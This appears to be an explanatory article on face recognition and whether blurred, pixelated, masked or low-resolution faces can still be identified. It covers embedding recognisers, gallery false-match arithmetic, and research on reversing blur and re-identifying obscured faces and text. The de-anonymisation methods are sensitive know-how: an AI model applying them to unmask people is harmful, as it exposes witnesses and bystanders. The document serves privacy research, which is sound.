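# Can an obscured face still be recognised? Face recognition under blurring, pixelation, masks and poor image quality

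## What does it take to identify a face, and how are faces obscured?

Face recognition is the use of software to identify the person in a photograph, or to check whether two photographs show the same person. People use it to unlock their phones, border officers use it to check travellers against their passports, and police use it to search stored portraits for a suspect. The face in a photograph is often obscured, meaning that the image lacks detail, either because someone hid it or because the picture was taken in poor conditions. For example, broadcasters blur witnesses' faces, shoppers wear masks, and a camera across the street may record a head only a few dozen pixels wide.

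Software may still be able to identify somebody from an obscured image by picking them from a list of people, which doesn't require reconstructing their face. An image generator can turn the same image into a sharp, lifelike face, but that face may not belong to any real person.

### From a photograph to a score

A recogniser is a trained model that turns a face image into a list of numbers, or directly into a name. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation from the US standards agency NIST, describes the usual steps. Software first finds the face in the picture and aligns it so that the eyes and mouth are in the same position in every picture. A neural network then converts the aligned crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images of the same person. The software compares two embeddings to get a similarity score, and treats the two faces as the same person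 if the score reaches a threshold.

The similarity score is commonly the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. For embeddings $a$ and $b$,

$$\operatorname{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}=\cos\theta .$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides out each list's length as a vector, so the score depends only on direction. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, two at right angles score 0, and two that point in opposite directions score −1.

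ArcFace is a widely used method for training a network to produce embeddings that behave like this. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, trained networks on labelled photographs, in one case 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people. They used five facial points to crop each face to 112 by 112 pixels, and the network turned each crop into 512 numbers. During training, each person also has a direction in the same 512-dimensional space, which acts as the centre for their photographs. For each photograph, the training procedure measures the angle between its embedding and every centre, then adjusts the network and the centres so that the correct person's centre is nearest.

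So far this is ordinary classification. ArcFace adds a handicap: before scoring a photograph, it adds a fixed margin of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle between the photograph and the correct centre. Suppose a photograph lies 40 degrees from its own centre and 60 degrees from the nearest stranger's. An ordinary classifier has already got it right. With the margin, 40 degrees counts as 69, the stranger appears closer, and training continues to push. The network can only get rid of such errors by gathering each person's photographs into a tight bundle and leaving wide gaps between the bundles. The quantity it minimises for each photograph is

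$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}},$$

where $\theta_y$ is the angle to the correct centre, the $\theta_j$ are the angles to everyone else's, $m$ is the margin, and $s$ is a scaling constant, 64 in this case. In the training runs of Deng and colleagues, the angle to the correct centre began near 90 degrees, a cosine of 0, and ended near 30 degrees, a cosine of about 0.87.

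After training, they discarded the centres and kept only the network. Because the recogniser works by embedding any two faces and comparing them, it can handle people who were not in its training data. This also makes obscured faces difficult, because a blurred or half-covered crop still yields 512 numbers, but a network that was trained only on clear faces has had no training on where those numbers should fall. Recognition may also fail earlier, if the software cannot find the eyes and mouth it needs to align the face.

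### Comparing two faces

Verification means deciding whether two images show the same person. *Robustness Analysis of Face Obscuration* (Hao, Güera and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who sees a blurred figure on the television news and wants to know whether it is a person they know. The recogniser compares a clear photograph of the acquaintance with a frame from the broadcast and scores the pair.

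A threshold then separates acceptable scores from the rest. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. Raising the threshold lowers that rate but causes more misses, in which two images of the same person score too low. The system's owner chooses the balance. A phone owner might tolerate an occasional refusal in order to keep strangers out, whereas an investigator might prefer extra false matches to missing the right person.

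A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how often pairs of strangers score as high. Grother ran several commercial algorithms on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2024 gave the pair 6803.72, and another from 2025 gave it 0.4118. The vendors use different scales, but both scores were strong matches that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. An algorithm from 2014 gave the pair 2521, a score that 48% of stranger pairs reach.

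Researchers often compare recognisers using the AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random same-person pair scores higher than a random different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, so an AUC reliably above 0.5 means that obscured faces retain some identity information. How useful that information is for finding someone's name depends on how many people have to be searched.

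### Finding a name

Identifying a face means finding which person in a set of known people an image shows. The named images of these people are called the gallery. Many experiments on obscured faces use a closed set, in which the person shown is known to be among the candidates. The FaceScrub collection, which Hao and colleagues used, holds 106,863 photographs of 530 people, so a random guess is right once in 530 attempts, or 0.19% of the time. Even an accuracy of 19% is therefore a hundred times better than chance.

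Closed-set tests also make recognition easier than it usually is outside the laboratory. Every test photograph shows someone on a known list, and the list has only a few hundred names. A recogniser built for such a test would assign one of the 530 names even to a photograph of a stranger.

An open search does not assume that the person is in the gallery. Grother describes two ways that systems handle this. Investigators may ask for a fixed number of candidates, say the eight highest scores, and review them by eye. If the person is not in the gallery, all eight candidates are wrong, and the reviewer has to recognise that. Police in Michigan and New Jersey have arrested the wrong man after searches of this general kind. The system can instead return only candidates who score above a threshold, in which case the size of the gallery becomes decisive.

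Take a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, which would be strict for a single comparison, and a gallery of one million people, none of whom is the person in the photograph. The search makes a million comparisons, and on average

$$1{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{100{,}000}=10$$

of them are wrong matches. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) gives the chance that a search of $N$ people returns at least one wrong match:

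$$1-(1-\mathrm{FMR})^{N},$$

with FMR for the false match rate. In the example this comes to more than 99.99%. At a rate of 1 in a million, which Apple states for unlocking a phone by face, 63% of searches would still return a stranger. Bringing the figure down to 1% takes a false match rate of about 1 in 100 million.

Small galleries also produce regular false alarms if they are searched often. In an example from Grother, a casino compares each of its 10,000 daily visitors with a list of 500 known cheats, at a false match rate of 1 in a million. One search in 2,000 wrongly flags a visitor as a cheat, or five visitors a day.

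A recogniser with a high AUC can still fail to pick the right person out of a large gallery. An AUC of 0.99 means that a random stranger outscores a random true match 1% of the time. In a gallery of a million, an average of 10,000 strangers would therefore score higher than the right person. The same recogniser could be very effective for someone choosing among six colleagues.

The simple multiplication has limits. NIST notes that a significant minority of search algorithms do more than run one comparison per gallery entry, and that some of these keep false alarms roughly constant as the gallery grows. False match rates also differ between groups of people. For one 2023 algorithm at a single threshold, Grother reports a rate of about 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. Poor images can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows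 a low-resolution comparison in which two different people receive a high score. A threshold tuned on clear portraits may therefore let through far more wrong matches when the faces are obscured.

### How faces lose their detail

The best systems now identify people very reliably from good images. Grother placed his own 2004 portrait in a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. Searches using photographs taken as late as 2021, and one from 2014 with his head turned 90 degrees, ranked the portrait first with a high score. He expects a current leading algorithm to succeed every time if the person is in the gallery, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality problems are limited. He lists blur, low resolution and occlusion (an object or a drawn box covering part of the face) among these problems, so obscuring a face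 takes the image outside the conditions under which recognisers normally work.

| Way of obscuring | Effect on the image | Everyday use or cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights that follow a bell curve | Online street maps, which blur passers-by |
| Pixelation, or mosaicing | Square blocks, each in its average colour, replace the fine detail | Television interviews with anonymous guests |
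| Noise | Random errors alter the pixel values | A camera working in dim light |
| Black box | A drawn bar or rectangle covers the eyes or the whole face | Newspaper photographs of defendants |
| Worn mask | Cloth or paper covers the nose, mouth and chin | Hospital work, or an epidemic |
| Low resolution | The face occupies too few pixels to show its features | A security camera far from its subject |
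| Replacement by another face | A different or artificial face takes the place of the real one | Street footage that researchers want to share as training data |

Black boxes and worn masks hide one region of the face completely and leave the rest unchanged. Blur, pixelation and low resolution reduce detail across the whole face. A single picture can combine several of these, as when a distant camera films a masked man at night. Other methods replace the face. K-same, for example, publishes an average of several similar faces in place of each original.

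Whether an obscured face looks anonymous to a viewer is a poor guide to whether it can be identified. Newton, Sweeney and Malin (2003), in *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images*, a technical report published as a journal article in 2005, mention a television interview in which the disguise failed and a lawsuit followed. They also tested face recognition software and found that its success on obscured faces depended heavily on what the person running it did.

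### Uninformed and informed attackers

Privacy researchers call anyone who tries to identify an obscured face an attacker, whatever the motive. An uninformed attacker applies an ordinary recogniser, unchanged, to the obscured face. An informed attacker can produce similarly obscured images and train a recogniser on them. Newton and colleagues called these two approaches "naive" and "parrot" recognition, the latter because it repeats whatever the publisher did to the picture.

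They took 200 portraits from FERET, a US Army collection, and used Eigenfaces, a recogniser from 1991 that describes each face by how it differs from an average face. For the naive test, they obscured one set of portraits and compared it with a gallery of clear ones. For the parrot test, they obscured the gallery in the same way and retrained Eigenfaces on the obscured portraits. A random guess would be right 0.5% of the time.

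| Alteration | Naive recognition, correct | Parrot recognition, correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Bar over the eyes | 2% | 100% |
| T-shaped mask over eyes and nose | 1% | 100% |
| Pixelation | 99% | 100% |
| Whole face blacked out | 0% | 0% |

The bar appears to protect very well in the middle column and not at all in the right-hand one, although the pictures are the same. A recogniser that has never seen a black bar treats it as part of the face, so every obscured portrait looks very different from every clear one. When all the gallery portraits have the same bar, it no longer distinguishes anybody, and the recogniser matches portraits by the mouth, chin and cheeks. A wholly black image leaves nothing to compare, so an attacker gains nothing by blacking out the gallery portraits too.

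These percentages overstate what an attacker could usually achieve, because Newton and colleagues matched each portrait with an altered copy of the same photograph, which real attackers seldom have. They did this deliberately, so that ordinary recognition failures would not be mistaken for protection. Given two different photographs of each person, taken within five minutes of each other, Eigenfaces recognised a little over 70% of clear faces. The 100% figures are therefore good evidence that the obscured portraits remain distinct from one another, but weaker evidence that a new photograph of the same person could be matched to them. Using the same photograph does less to explain the gap between the two columns, though even a small change of procedure could produce a gap. With random noise in 68% of the pixels, naive recognition identified 1% of faces, but it identified 70% when the noisy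 images served as the gallery and the clear ones as the queries.

*Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2022) argues that most evaluations of face anonymisation unrealistically assume an attacker who is unaware of it, when anybody can see that a face is blurred. If such an attacker succeeds, the face was badly hidden, but a failure proves very little, because the recogniser may be at fault and the next person may adapt theirs. The paper also argues that a protection method should be tested against the worst case. This seems right for published pictures in particular, because a publisher cannot recall an image once others have copied it, or control which software they will use on it years later.

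An attacker can often become informed easily, because blur and pixelation are standard functions in image software and can be applied to a collection of clear faces. Todt and colleagues describe a social media site that automatically anonymises bystanders. The attacker uploads their own photographs and downloads the altered versions, which gives them matching pairs to train on without knowing how the site's method works.

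Attackers also differ in how much they know about the obscuring method. Hao and colleagues tested three levels: an attacker who knows nothing about obscuring, one who has trained on methods other than the one used, and one who knows the exact method and its settings, such as the strength of a blur. They regard the best-informed attacker as the most realistic. That may be too pessimistic for a single old photograph of unknown origin, where the attacker would have to estimate the settings. However much they train, attackers still need an identified photograph of the person, or a gallery that contains one, to put a name to the face.

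## How much information do blurring, pixelation and covering remove?

Even a well-informed attacker can only use the information left in the obscured image. The amount left depends on how blurring, pixelation or covering changes the pixel values.

A computer stores a greyscale photograph as a grid of whole numbers, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour photograph has three of these grids, one each for red, green and blue, and editing software obscures all three in the same way.

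A black box is the simplest operation: the software replaces every number in the chosen area with 0. In pixelation, if a block is $n$ pixels wide and holds the values $x_1,\dots,x_{n^2}$, each of its pixels becomes

$$p=\frac{x_1+x_2+\dots+x_{n^2}}{n^2}.$$

Gaussian blur computes a separate weighted average for every pixel. The new value at position $(i,j)$ is

$$b(i,j)=\sum_{u,v}w(u,v)\,x(i+u,\,j+v),\qquad w(u,v)=\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-(u^2+v^2)/(2\sigma^2)},$$

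where $Z$ is a constant that makes the weights add up to 1. The standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the strength of the blur. At $\sigma=5$, a pixel five places away counts 61% as much as the central pixel, and one 15 places away counts about 1% as much.

Pixelating a 100-by-100-pixel face with 10-by-10-pixel blocks reduces 10,000 pixel values to 100. Blurring it still produces 10,000 values, each a different mixture of the originals, so there are as many equations as unknowns.

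### Undoing a blur

Pixel values cannot be recovered from a single average. As the blogger lcamtuf points out in *It's all a blur*, an average of 3 may come from 1 and 5 or from 3 and 3. More can be recovered from overlapping averages, because each shares most of its pixels with the next.

Suppose a row of four pixels has the values 30, 90, 60 and 120, and the pixels to its left are black, with a value of 0. A simple blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and the two pixels before it, which gives 10, 40, 60 and 90. Someone who has only the blurred row, but knows that the pixels to its left were black, can recover the original values. The first average covers two black pixels and one unknown, so the unknown is 3 × 10 = 30. The second covers one black pixel, the 30 and the second unknown, which is 3 × 40 − 30 = 90. The third unknown is 3 × 60 − 30 − 90 = 60, and the last is 3 ×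 90 − 90 − 60 = 120.

lcamtuf used this method on a detail of Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus*, after blurring it sideways with a window of 151 pixels. Individual strands of hair reappeared, though with visible noise. The noise came from rounding. Image files usually store whole numbers, so an average of 40.33 becomes 40, and the recovery multiplies that small error by the width of the window and passes it on to later pixels. When lcamtuf blurred the picture vertically as well, noise overwhelmed the reconstruction unless the window was fairly small.

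lcamtuf made the blur reversible again by giving the original pixel somewhat more weight in each average. With a window of 200 pixels, the picture still looked heavily blurred, but it could be recovered even from a JPEG saved at 75% quality.

Gaussian blur has more complicated weights, but it too amounts to a set of linear equations. Embree (2025), in *Regularizing Ill-Posed Inverse Problems*, writes them for a one-dimensional image as

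$$A f=b,$$

where $f$ is the list of original pixels, $b$ is the list of blurred ones, and each row of the matrix $A$ holds the weights for one blurred pixel. If $A$ has an inverse, then $f=A^{-1}b$ gives back the original. For an exact Gaussian blur it does have one: no two different images have the same blurred version. In principle, then, exact Gaussian blur is completely reversible.

In practice the formula fails badly. Embree took a barcode of 570 points, each either 0 or 1, applied a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of about 4 points, and multiplied the result by the inverse matrix. Although there was no camera noise and the computer carried about 16 significant digits, rounding errors produced values more than 100 times too large. In another test, with a plain averaging blur, noise of 0.1% spoiled the recovery and noise of 1% made it useless.

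Embree explains that two quite different images can become almost identical when blurred. Reversing the blur then depends on differences between them that are smaller than the errors.

### Which details survive rounding

Some details of a blurred face can be recovered easily, and others are lost permanently. *Linear Inverse Problems and Regression*, a chapter of an MIT textbook on computational photography, explains why by treating an image as a sum of waves. Long waves carry the broad shading of a face, and short ones carry edges and fine texture. The chapter shows that a blur multiplies each wave by its own factor, so undoing the blur means dividing by that factor. If the blur weakened a wave a hundredfold, the division strengthens it a hundredfold, along with any error introduced after the blurring.

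For Gaussian blur with standard deviation $\sigma$, a wave with a wavelength of $L$ pixels keeps this share of its amplitude:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2\pi\sigma}{L}\right)^{2}\right).$$

The factor becomes extremely small but never exactly zero, which is why the exact blur is reversible. The table shows how a blur with $\sigma=5$ affects waves that originally rise and fall by 50 grey levels around their average.

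| Wavelength in pixels | Amplitude after blurring, in grey levels | Factor by which undoing the blur multiplies errors |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 36.7 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 14.6 | 3.4 |
| 15 | 5.6 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 139 |
| 5 | 0.00000013 | about 370 million |

After blurring, a brightness wave with a wavelength of 20 pixels still swings by 14.6 levels. Rounding to whole numbers changes each pixel by at most half a level, so the wave is still there. Anyone who knows the strength of the blur can restore it quite accurately.

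At 10 pixels, only 0.36 of a level remains. If the average grey is 120, the blurred values run from 119.64 to 120.36 and all round to 120, so the wave is lost from the file. If the average is 120.4, the peaks reach 120.76 and round to 121 while the rest round to 120, which leaves a crude trace. But an attacker who tries to restore the wave must multiply everything at that wavelength by 139, which turns a rounding error of a tenth of a level into an error of 14 levels.

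Rounding makes the loss permanent, so a file with finer steps would lose less. In a 16-bit image, which divides the same range into 65,536 levels, the blurred 10-pixel wave would span about 92 steps on either side of its average. But finer storage only extends the limit to somewhat shorter waves. In Embree's barcode test, the finest possible pattern, alternating black and white points, shrank to roughly $10^{-35}$ of its original size, far too small to register in numbers stored to 16 digits.

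The formula depends only on the ratio of $\sigma$ to $L$, so doubling the strength of the blur doubles the wavelengths at which these losses occur. A blur setting of 5 pixels removes most of the structure from a face 40 pixels wide, but little more than skin texture from a face 800 pixels wide. A publisher who uses the same setting for every photograph therefore gives the least protection to people near the camera.

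Since exact inversion is so fragile, engineers usually look for an image whose blurred version comes close to the observed one, and add a penalty for implausible results:

$$\min_x\ \tfrac12\lVert Ax-y\rVert^2+\lambda R(x).$$

Here $y$ is the observed image, $R(x)$ is a penalty that is large for images that look wrong, such as those whose neighbouring pixels vary wildly, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Embree uses this approach, called regularisation, to recover barcodes. The penalty keeps errors from growing out of control, but it can't bring back a wave that rounding has erased. It only determines which of the many images that fit the evidence the computer returns. A penalty on roughness produces a soft picture. A model trained on thousands of faces can instead supply sharp eyelashes and pores, but it fills these in from what faces usually look like rather than recovering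 them by inversion.

All this assumes that the attacker knows how the image was blurred. lcamtuf notes that the pixel-by-pixel method works on digital blurring but not on an out-of-focus photograph, where the exact weights are unknown and the results are rarely as clean.

### Irreversible and unidentifiable

Pixelation loses information even when the averages are calculated exactly. A block of two pixels with an average of 58 could have started as any of 117 pairs, from 0 and 116 to 116 and 0. A block of 100 pixels has vastly more possible originals, and because blocks don't overlap, neighbouring averages provide no further equations for its pixels. Pixelating an image a second time on the same grid changes nothing, because the average of a uniform block is the value it already has. The pixelated image is therefore one of the images that could have produced it, and no calculation from the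 averages alone can identify the real one.

An investigator may be able to identify a pixelated face without recovering the original pixels. Suppose she has clear photographs of two people and knows that a pixelated picture shows one of them. She pixelates both photographs on the same grid as the picture. In one block, the average brightness is 25 in the first person's photograph and 60 in the second person's. The pixelated picture has 58 in that block, which is 33 levels from the first person and 2 from the second, so the block is evidence that the picture shows the second person.

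The strength of this evidence depends on how much a block's average varies between photographs of the same person. If changes in light and pose shift it according to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 levels, then a value of 58 is

$$\frac{e^{-(58-60)^2/(2\cdot 10^2)}}{e^{-(58-25)^2/(2\cdot 10^2)}}\approx 227$$

times as likely for the second person as for the first. With a standard deviation of 40 levels the ratio drops to 1.4, and the block is worth very little. But a face usually covers many blocks, and if their errors are independent the ratios multiply, so ten blocks as weak as this one would together give a ratio of about 30. This is a closed-set comparison, so it would favour the second person even if the picture showed a stranger.

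An obscured image is irreversible if nobody can compute the original from it, and unidentifiable if nobody can work out whom it shows. Pixelation is always irreversible, but a pixelated face may be easy to identify. Conversely, Photoshop's twirl filter can make a face unrecognisable to a viewer, but anyone with the software can reverse the effect.

*On the (In)effectiveness of Mosaicing and Blurring as Tools for Document Redaction* (Hill, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) states that neither pixelation nor blurring is reversible in general, but shows how to read hidden words without reversing either process. The simplest way is to guess a string of characters, render it in the same font, pixelate it on the same grid and compare the result with the published image. Since blocks at one end of a line do not depend on letters at the other, a computer can do this a few characters at a time.

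Comparison alone can't distinguish two candidates with the same averages. If one block exactly covers two letters, "qu" and "uq" look identical after pixelation. Hill and colleagues resolved such ties with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers a sequence of hidden states (here, letters) from the observable patterns they produce (here, blocks). Because "qu" is far more common than "uq" in the English sentences used for training, the model gave it a higher probability. It then picked the most probable sequence of letters for the whole line.

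With blocks as large as the font size, the recovered sentences scored between 91% and 96% on a scale that deducts points for every wrong, missing or extra character. Text that scores above 70% is easy to read. The method still produced readable text after the heaviest JPEG compression, and after Gaussian blur with a radius of up to 45 pixels on 24-point type, whereas plain comparison worked only up to 15 pixels. On random seven-digit account numbers, which have no grammar to help, accuracy fell once a block was wide enough to span several digits, and a single block over the whole number would leave no more usable information than a black bar.

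For the attack to work, Hill and colleagues had to find the font, the block size and the exact position of the grid, and their scores dropped quickly with each pixel of error in that position. Faces have no alphabet from which to build the candidates. A gallery of known people can be used instead, but photographs of one person vary far more than copies of a printed letter, so the block averages are weaker evidence.

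### What a black box leaves behind

A black box looks the same whatever face is under it, so the covered area can't be restored or identified. Hill and colleagues recommend a solid bar for any text that matters or, better still, replacement text, because a bar still shows how long the hidden passage was. A box over a face also leaves some information visible. A viewer may recognise a footballer by his shirt number even when his whole head is blacked out.

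The covered pixels can also leave traces outside the box. Ho and Chang (2008), in *Residual Information of Redacted Images Hidden in the Compression Artifacts*, studied pictures that had been compressed before they were covered, which includes most phone photographs. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores each block as a mixture of patterns, with the amount of each pattern rounded. The rounding creates small errors across the block that depend on all of its pixels. If the edge of the box cuts through a block, the visible part still contains faint errors that depend on the hidden part.

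Ho and Chang used these errors to guess whether a box in a scanned form hid the word "Yes" or "No". They placed each word under the box, simulated the compression and checked which result fitted the visible pixels better. The guesses were noticeably better than chance only if the final save was of much higher quality than the original compression and their versions of the two words were close to the real ones. When the final save was of low quality, the success rate fell to about 50%. Covering more of a block also weakened the attack. Ho and Chang conclude that the traces may distinguish a few known candidates but aren't enough to reconstruct the original. For a box over an entire face the risk looks very small, since the traces lie in a narrow strip around the edge and the attacker would need near-exact copies of the hidden picture. The publisher can avoid the risk altogether by covering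 the face before the first compression.

### Searching for the image behind a blur

The calculations above suggest that much can be recovered from a moderately blurred image. In December 2025, researchers at Meta tested this on the blurring functions that people use. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025) examines how to publish large image collections for AI training without exposing the people in them. Blur is the standard choice for this, but the researchers found that it offers little advantage over pixelation or a black box. Each method lowered the accuracy of a model that sorts everyday photographs into 1,000 categories by less than one percentage point.

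Their method for reversing a blur does not compute an inverse matrix. It searches for an image that yields the observed blur:

$$x^{*}=\arg\min_x\lVert y-G(x)\rVert,$$

where $y$ is the published image and $G$ is the blurring code. The search starts from random noise. It blurs the current guess, measures how far the result is from the published image, adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the difference, and repeats this 5,000 times.

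To find that direction, the computer has to calculate how the output of $G$ responds to small changes in each pixel. Rounding in real blurring software makes this difficult. PIL, a widely used image library, approximates a Gaussian blur by averaging three times along the rows and three times along the columns, and it rounds after each pass, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output. Mahloujifar and colleagues rewrote PIL's function step by step, including how it handles image borders, and made the search treat each rounding step as if its output changed in proportion to its input. They did the same for OpenCV, another common library, and for a procedure that blends a blurred face smoothly into a sharp background.

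Each face shown as an example is the average of 30 runs from different random starts. The wave calculation suggests that averaging helps by cancelling out noise left over from those starts. Waves that the blur has nearly erased hardly affect the difference that the search minimises, so each run leaves them close to their random starting values.

The same search does not recover the original from a pixelated image. It immediately finds an image that reproduces the published blocks perfectly, but a vast number of images do this, including the pixelated image itself, and nothing in the search favours the original.

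### Measuring how alike two people become

Trying to reverse the obscuring only tests whether the original picture can be recovered. Mahloujifar and colleagues describe identification by treating each person as a probability distribution over the images a camera might record of their face in different light and from different angles. Obscuring protects people to the extent that it makes their distributions overlap.

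They measure the overlap by the Rényi divergence, a number that is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over a set of possible images, it is

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_x P(x)^{\alpha}\,Q(x)^{1-\alpha}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how much weight goes to images that are much likelier for one person than for the other.

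In a toy example, only four different photographs are possible. A picture of Anna is one of these four with probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and a picture of Beth with probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. With $\alpha=2$ and natural logarithms, the divergence is 1.40. An exact blur turns the four photographs into four different blurred ones with the same probabilities, so the divergence is still 1.40. A black box turns all four into the same image, so the divergence falls to 0.

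The effect of pixelation depends on which photographs end up with the same averages. If the first two become indistinguishable, and so do the last two, Anna's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and Beth's are 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence falls only to 1.18, and the two women are still fairly easy to tell apart. If instead the first photograph becomes indistinguishable from the last, and the middle two from each other, both women have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The divergence is then 0, and no recogniser could tell them apart, however much training it had.

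Mahloujifar and colleagues generalise these statements. Any operation that maps different images to different results, as full-precision Gaussian blur does, leaves the divergence unchanged. Covering the face with a black box reduces it to zero. Pixelation reduces it or leaves it unchanged. For example, an all-black image and an all-white image are just as distinct after pixelation as before. The researchers also prove an upper limit on the divergence for DP-Pix, which adds random noise to the pixelated blocks.

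The statement about blur doesn't fully apply to published files, because rounding makes some different images identical. Experiments are needed to show whether a real file keeps enough information for the face to be recognised. The statement about pixelation still holds after any later processing. Software that sharpens a pixelated face can add detail from other faces, but it can't restore differences between Anna and Beth that the averaging removed.

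### How well the reversal worked

To avoid the ethical problem of identifying real people, Mahloujifar and colleagues published no recognition rates for the reversed images of faces. They measured accuracy on licence plates, photographed house numbers and handwritten digits instead. They obscured each image, ran the search, and had software trained on clear images read the result. For the plates, accuracy is the share of individual characters read correctly.

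| Obscuring method | Licence plates, before → after reversal | House-number digits, before → after | Handwritten digits, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small blur | 35% → 88% | 56.8% → 84.2% | 47.8% → 79.8% |
| Large blur | 26% → 60% | 29.6% → 55.4% | 12.9% → 58.8% |
| Pixelation, 4×4 blocks | 24.6% → 24.6% | 25.9% → 25.9% | 23.5% → 23.4% |
| Pixelation, 2×2 blocks | 23% → 23% | 19.6% → 19.6% | 14.7% → 14.7% |
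| Pixelation, a single block | 22% → 22% | 19.6% → 19.6% | 5.6% → 5.6% |

On clear images, the software read 94.5% of the house-number digits and 98.8% of the handwritten ones. Reversal therefore recovered most of what a small blur had hidden and much of what a large one had, but it did not help with pixelation. The 24.6% score on pixelated plates is hardly a success either, because the plate reader scored 22% even when the whole plate was one flat colour. Mahloujifar and colleagues suspect that the reader had learned the fixed layout of European plates.

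The plate figures exaggerate the contrast between blurring and pixelation. "4×4" means four blocks across and four down, whatever the size of the image, so each block on a plate covers more than one character. The small blur on the plates had a radius of a fiftieth of the plate's diagonal, which is much narrower than a character. The handwritten digits are a fairer comparison. They are 28 pixels wide, so the blocks were 7 pixels wide and the blur radii were about 4 and 6 pixels. Blurring was still much easier to reverse than pixelation.

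The attacker in these tests also knew the exact blurring code, its settings, its rounding and the outline of the blurred area. Mahloujifar and colleagues chose this as the worst case, but argue that it is plausible because some publishers release their code along with their images.

### Recognising without reversing

All the results in the table come from software trained to read clear characters. In a separate test, Mahloujifar and colleagues simulated an informed attacker by training classifiers directly on obscured digits with the correct labels, without trying to reverse the obscuring.

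| Obscuring method | House-number digits, correct | Handwritten digits, correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small blur | 84% | 97.6% |
| Large blur | 72% | 95.8% |
| Pixelation, 4×4 blocks | 55.1% | 83.5% |
| Pixelation, 2×2 blocks | 23.8% | 51.2% |
| Pixelation, a single block | 19.6% | 22.1% |

For handwritten digits pixelated into 4×4 blocks, accuracy was 23.4% after the attempted reversal and 83.5% with a classifier trained on pixelated digits. In both tests, the sixteen grey values in each image were too few to restore the pen strokes, but they were usually enough for the trained classifier to identify the digit.

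Given only the average grey value of each handwritten digit, the classifier was still right 22.1% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing among ten digits, probably because a 1 uses less ink than an 8. House numbers vary in colour, lighting and background, so their average brightness is almost no help in identifying the digit. A classifier that always answered 1, the most common digit in that collection, would score 19.6%.

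Training also worked better than the reversal method against blur. The two tied at 84% on house numbers with a small blur, and training was clearly better in the other three blur tests. An attacker who only wants a name therefore gains little from restoring the picture first, provided they can collect enough labelled examples. Mahloujifar and colleagues think this is difficult with real-world images, although informed attackers can often make their own examples.

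Neither set of percentages applies to faces. There are only ten digits, and they have very different shapes, while a face may have to be distinguished from thousands of similar ones. The same number of blocks should therefore protect a face better than a digit, but not completely. McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) trained neural networks that identified blurred and pixelated faces.

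## Can people or trained networks identify a blurred or pixelated face?

Journalists have traditionally regarded a blurred face as hidden if they couldn't tell who it was. Demanet, Dhont and colleagues (2007) point out in *Pixelating Familiar People in the Media* that journalists usually don't know the people whose faces they hide, so they cannot judge whether a friend or relative would recognise them.

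### Viewers who know the face

Lander, Bruce and Hill (2001), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Pixelation and Blurring on Masking the Identity*, asked volunteers to identify famous people whose faces they knew well from short television clips, some moving and some still. They pixelated the faces in one experiment and blurred them in another. Viewers still recognised some of the faces, and did better with moving images than with stills.

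In the pixelation experiment, as summarised by Demanet and colleagues, viewers identified 78% of the famous people when the faces were 20 blocks wide and 55% when they were 10 blocks wide. Even among badly degraded stills, they recognised at least 35%. The viewers had no list of candidates and had to search all the faces they remembered, so 55% is more impressive than the same score would be if they were choosing from a few dozen names.

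The clips showed people's heads and shoulders, so hairstyles and glasses probably helped. Demanet and colleagues ran their own experiment to find out how much. They pixelated photographs of 90 famous and 90 unknown people so that each face was 8, 14 or 20 blocks wide from ear to ear. The pixelation covered the face alone, the face and hair, or the whole person down to the chest. Participants saw each picture for three seconds and tried to say who it was. Afterwards they saw the famous people without pixelation, and the researchers excluded anyone whom a participant didn't know.

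Across all conditions, participants identified 55.4% of the famous people and wrongly identified 7.8% of the unknown ones. Psychologists combine two such rates into a sensitivity index,

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of familiar people whom viewers correctly identify and $F$ is the share of unknown people whom they wrongly identify. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Someone who cannot tell familiar people from unknown ones has a $d'$ of 0. The two overall rates here correspond to 0.14 and −1.42, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.56.

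When the pixelation covered only the face, $d'$ stayed above 1 and participants identified at least 45% of the famous people, even at 8 blocks. At 20 blocks, also pixelating the hair and clothes made no measurable difference. At 8 blocks, pixelating the hair as well as the face clearly reduced recognition, and pixelating the clothes too reduced it further. Viewers seem to rely more on hair and clothing as the face becomes less useful. Even with the whole person pixelated at 8 blocks, $d'$ did not fall to 0.

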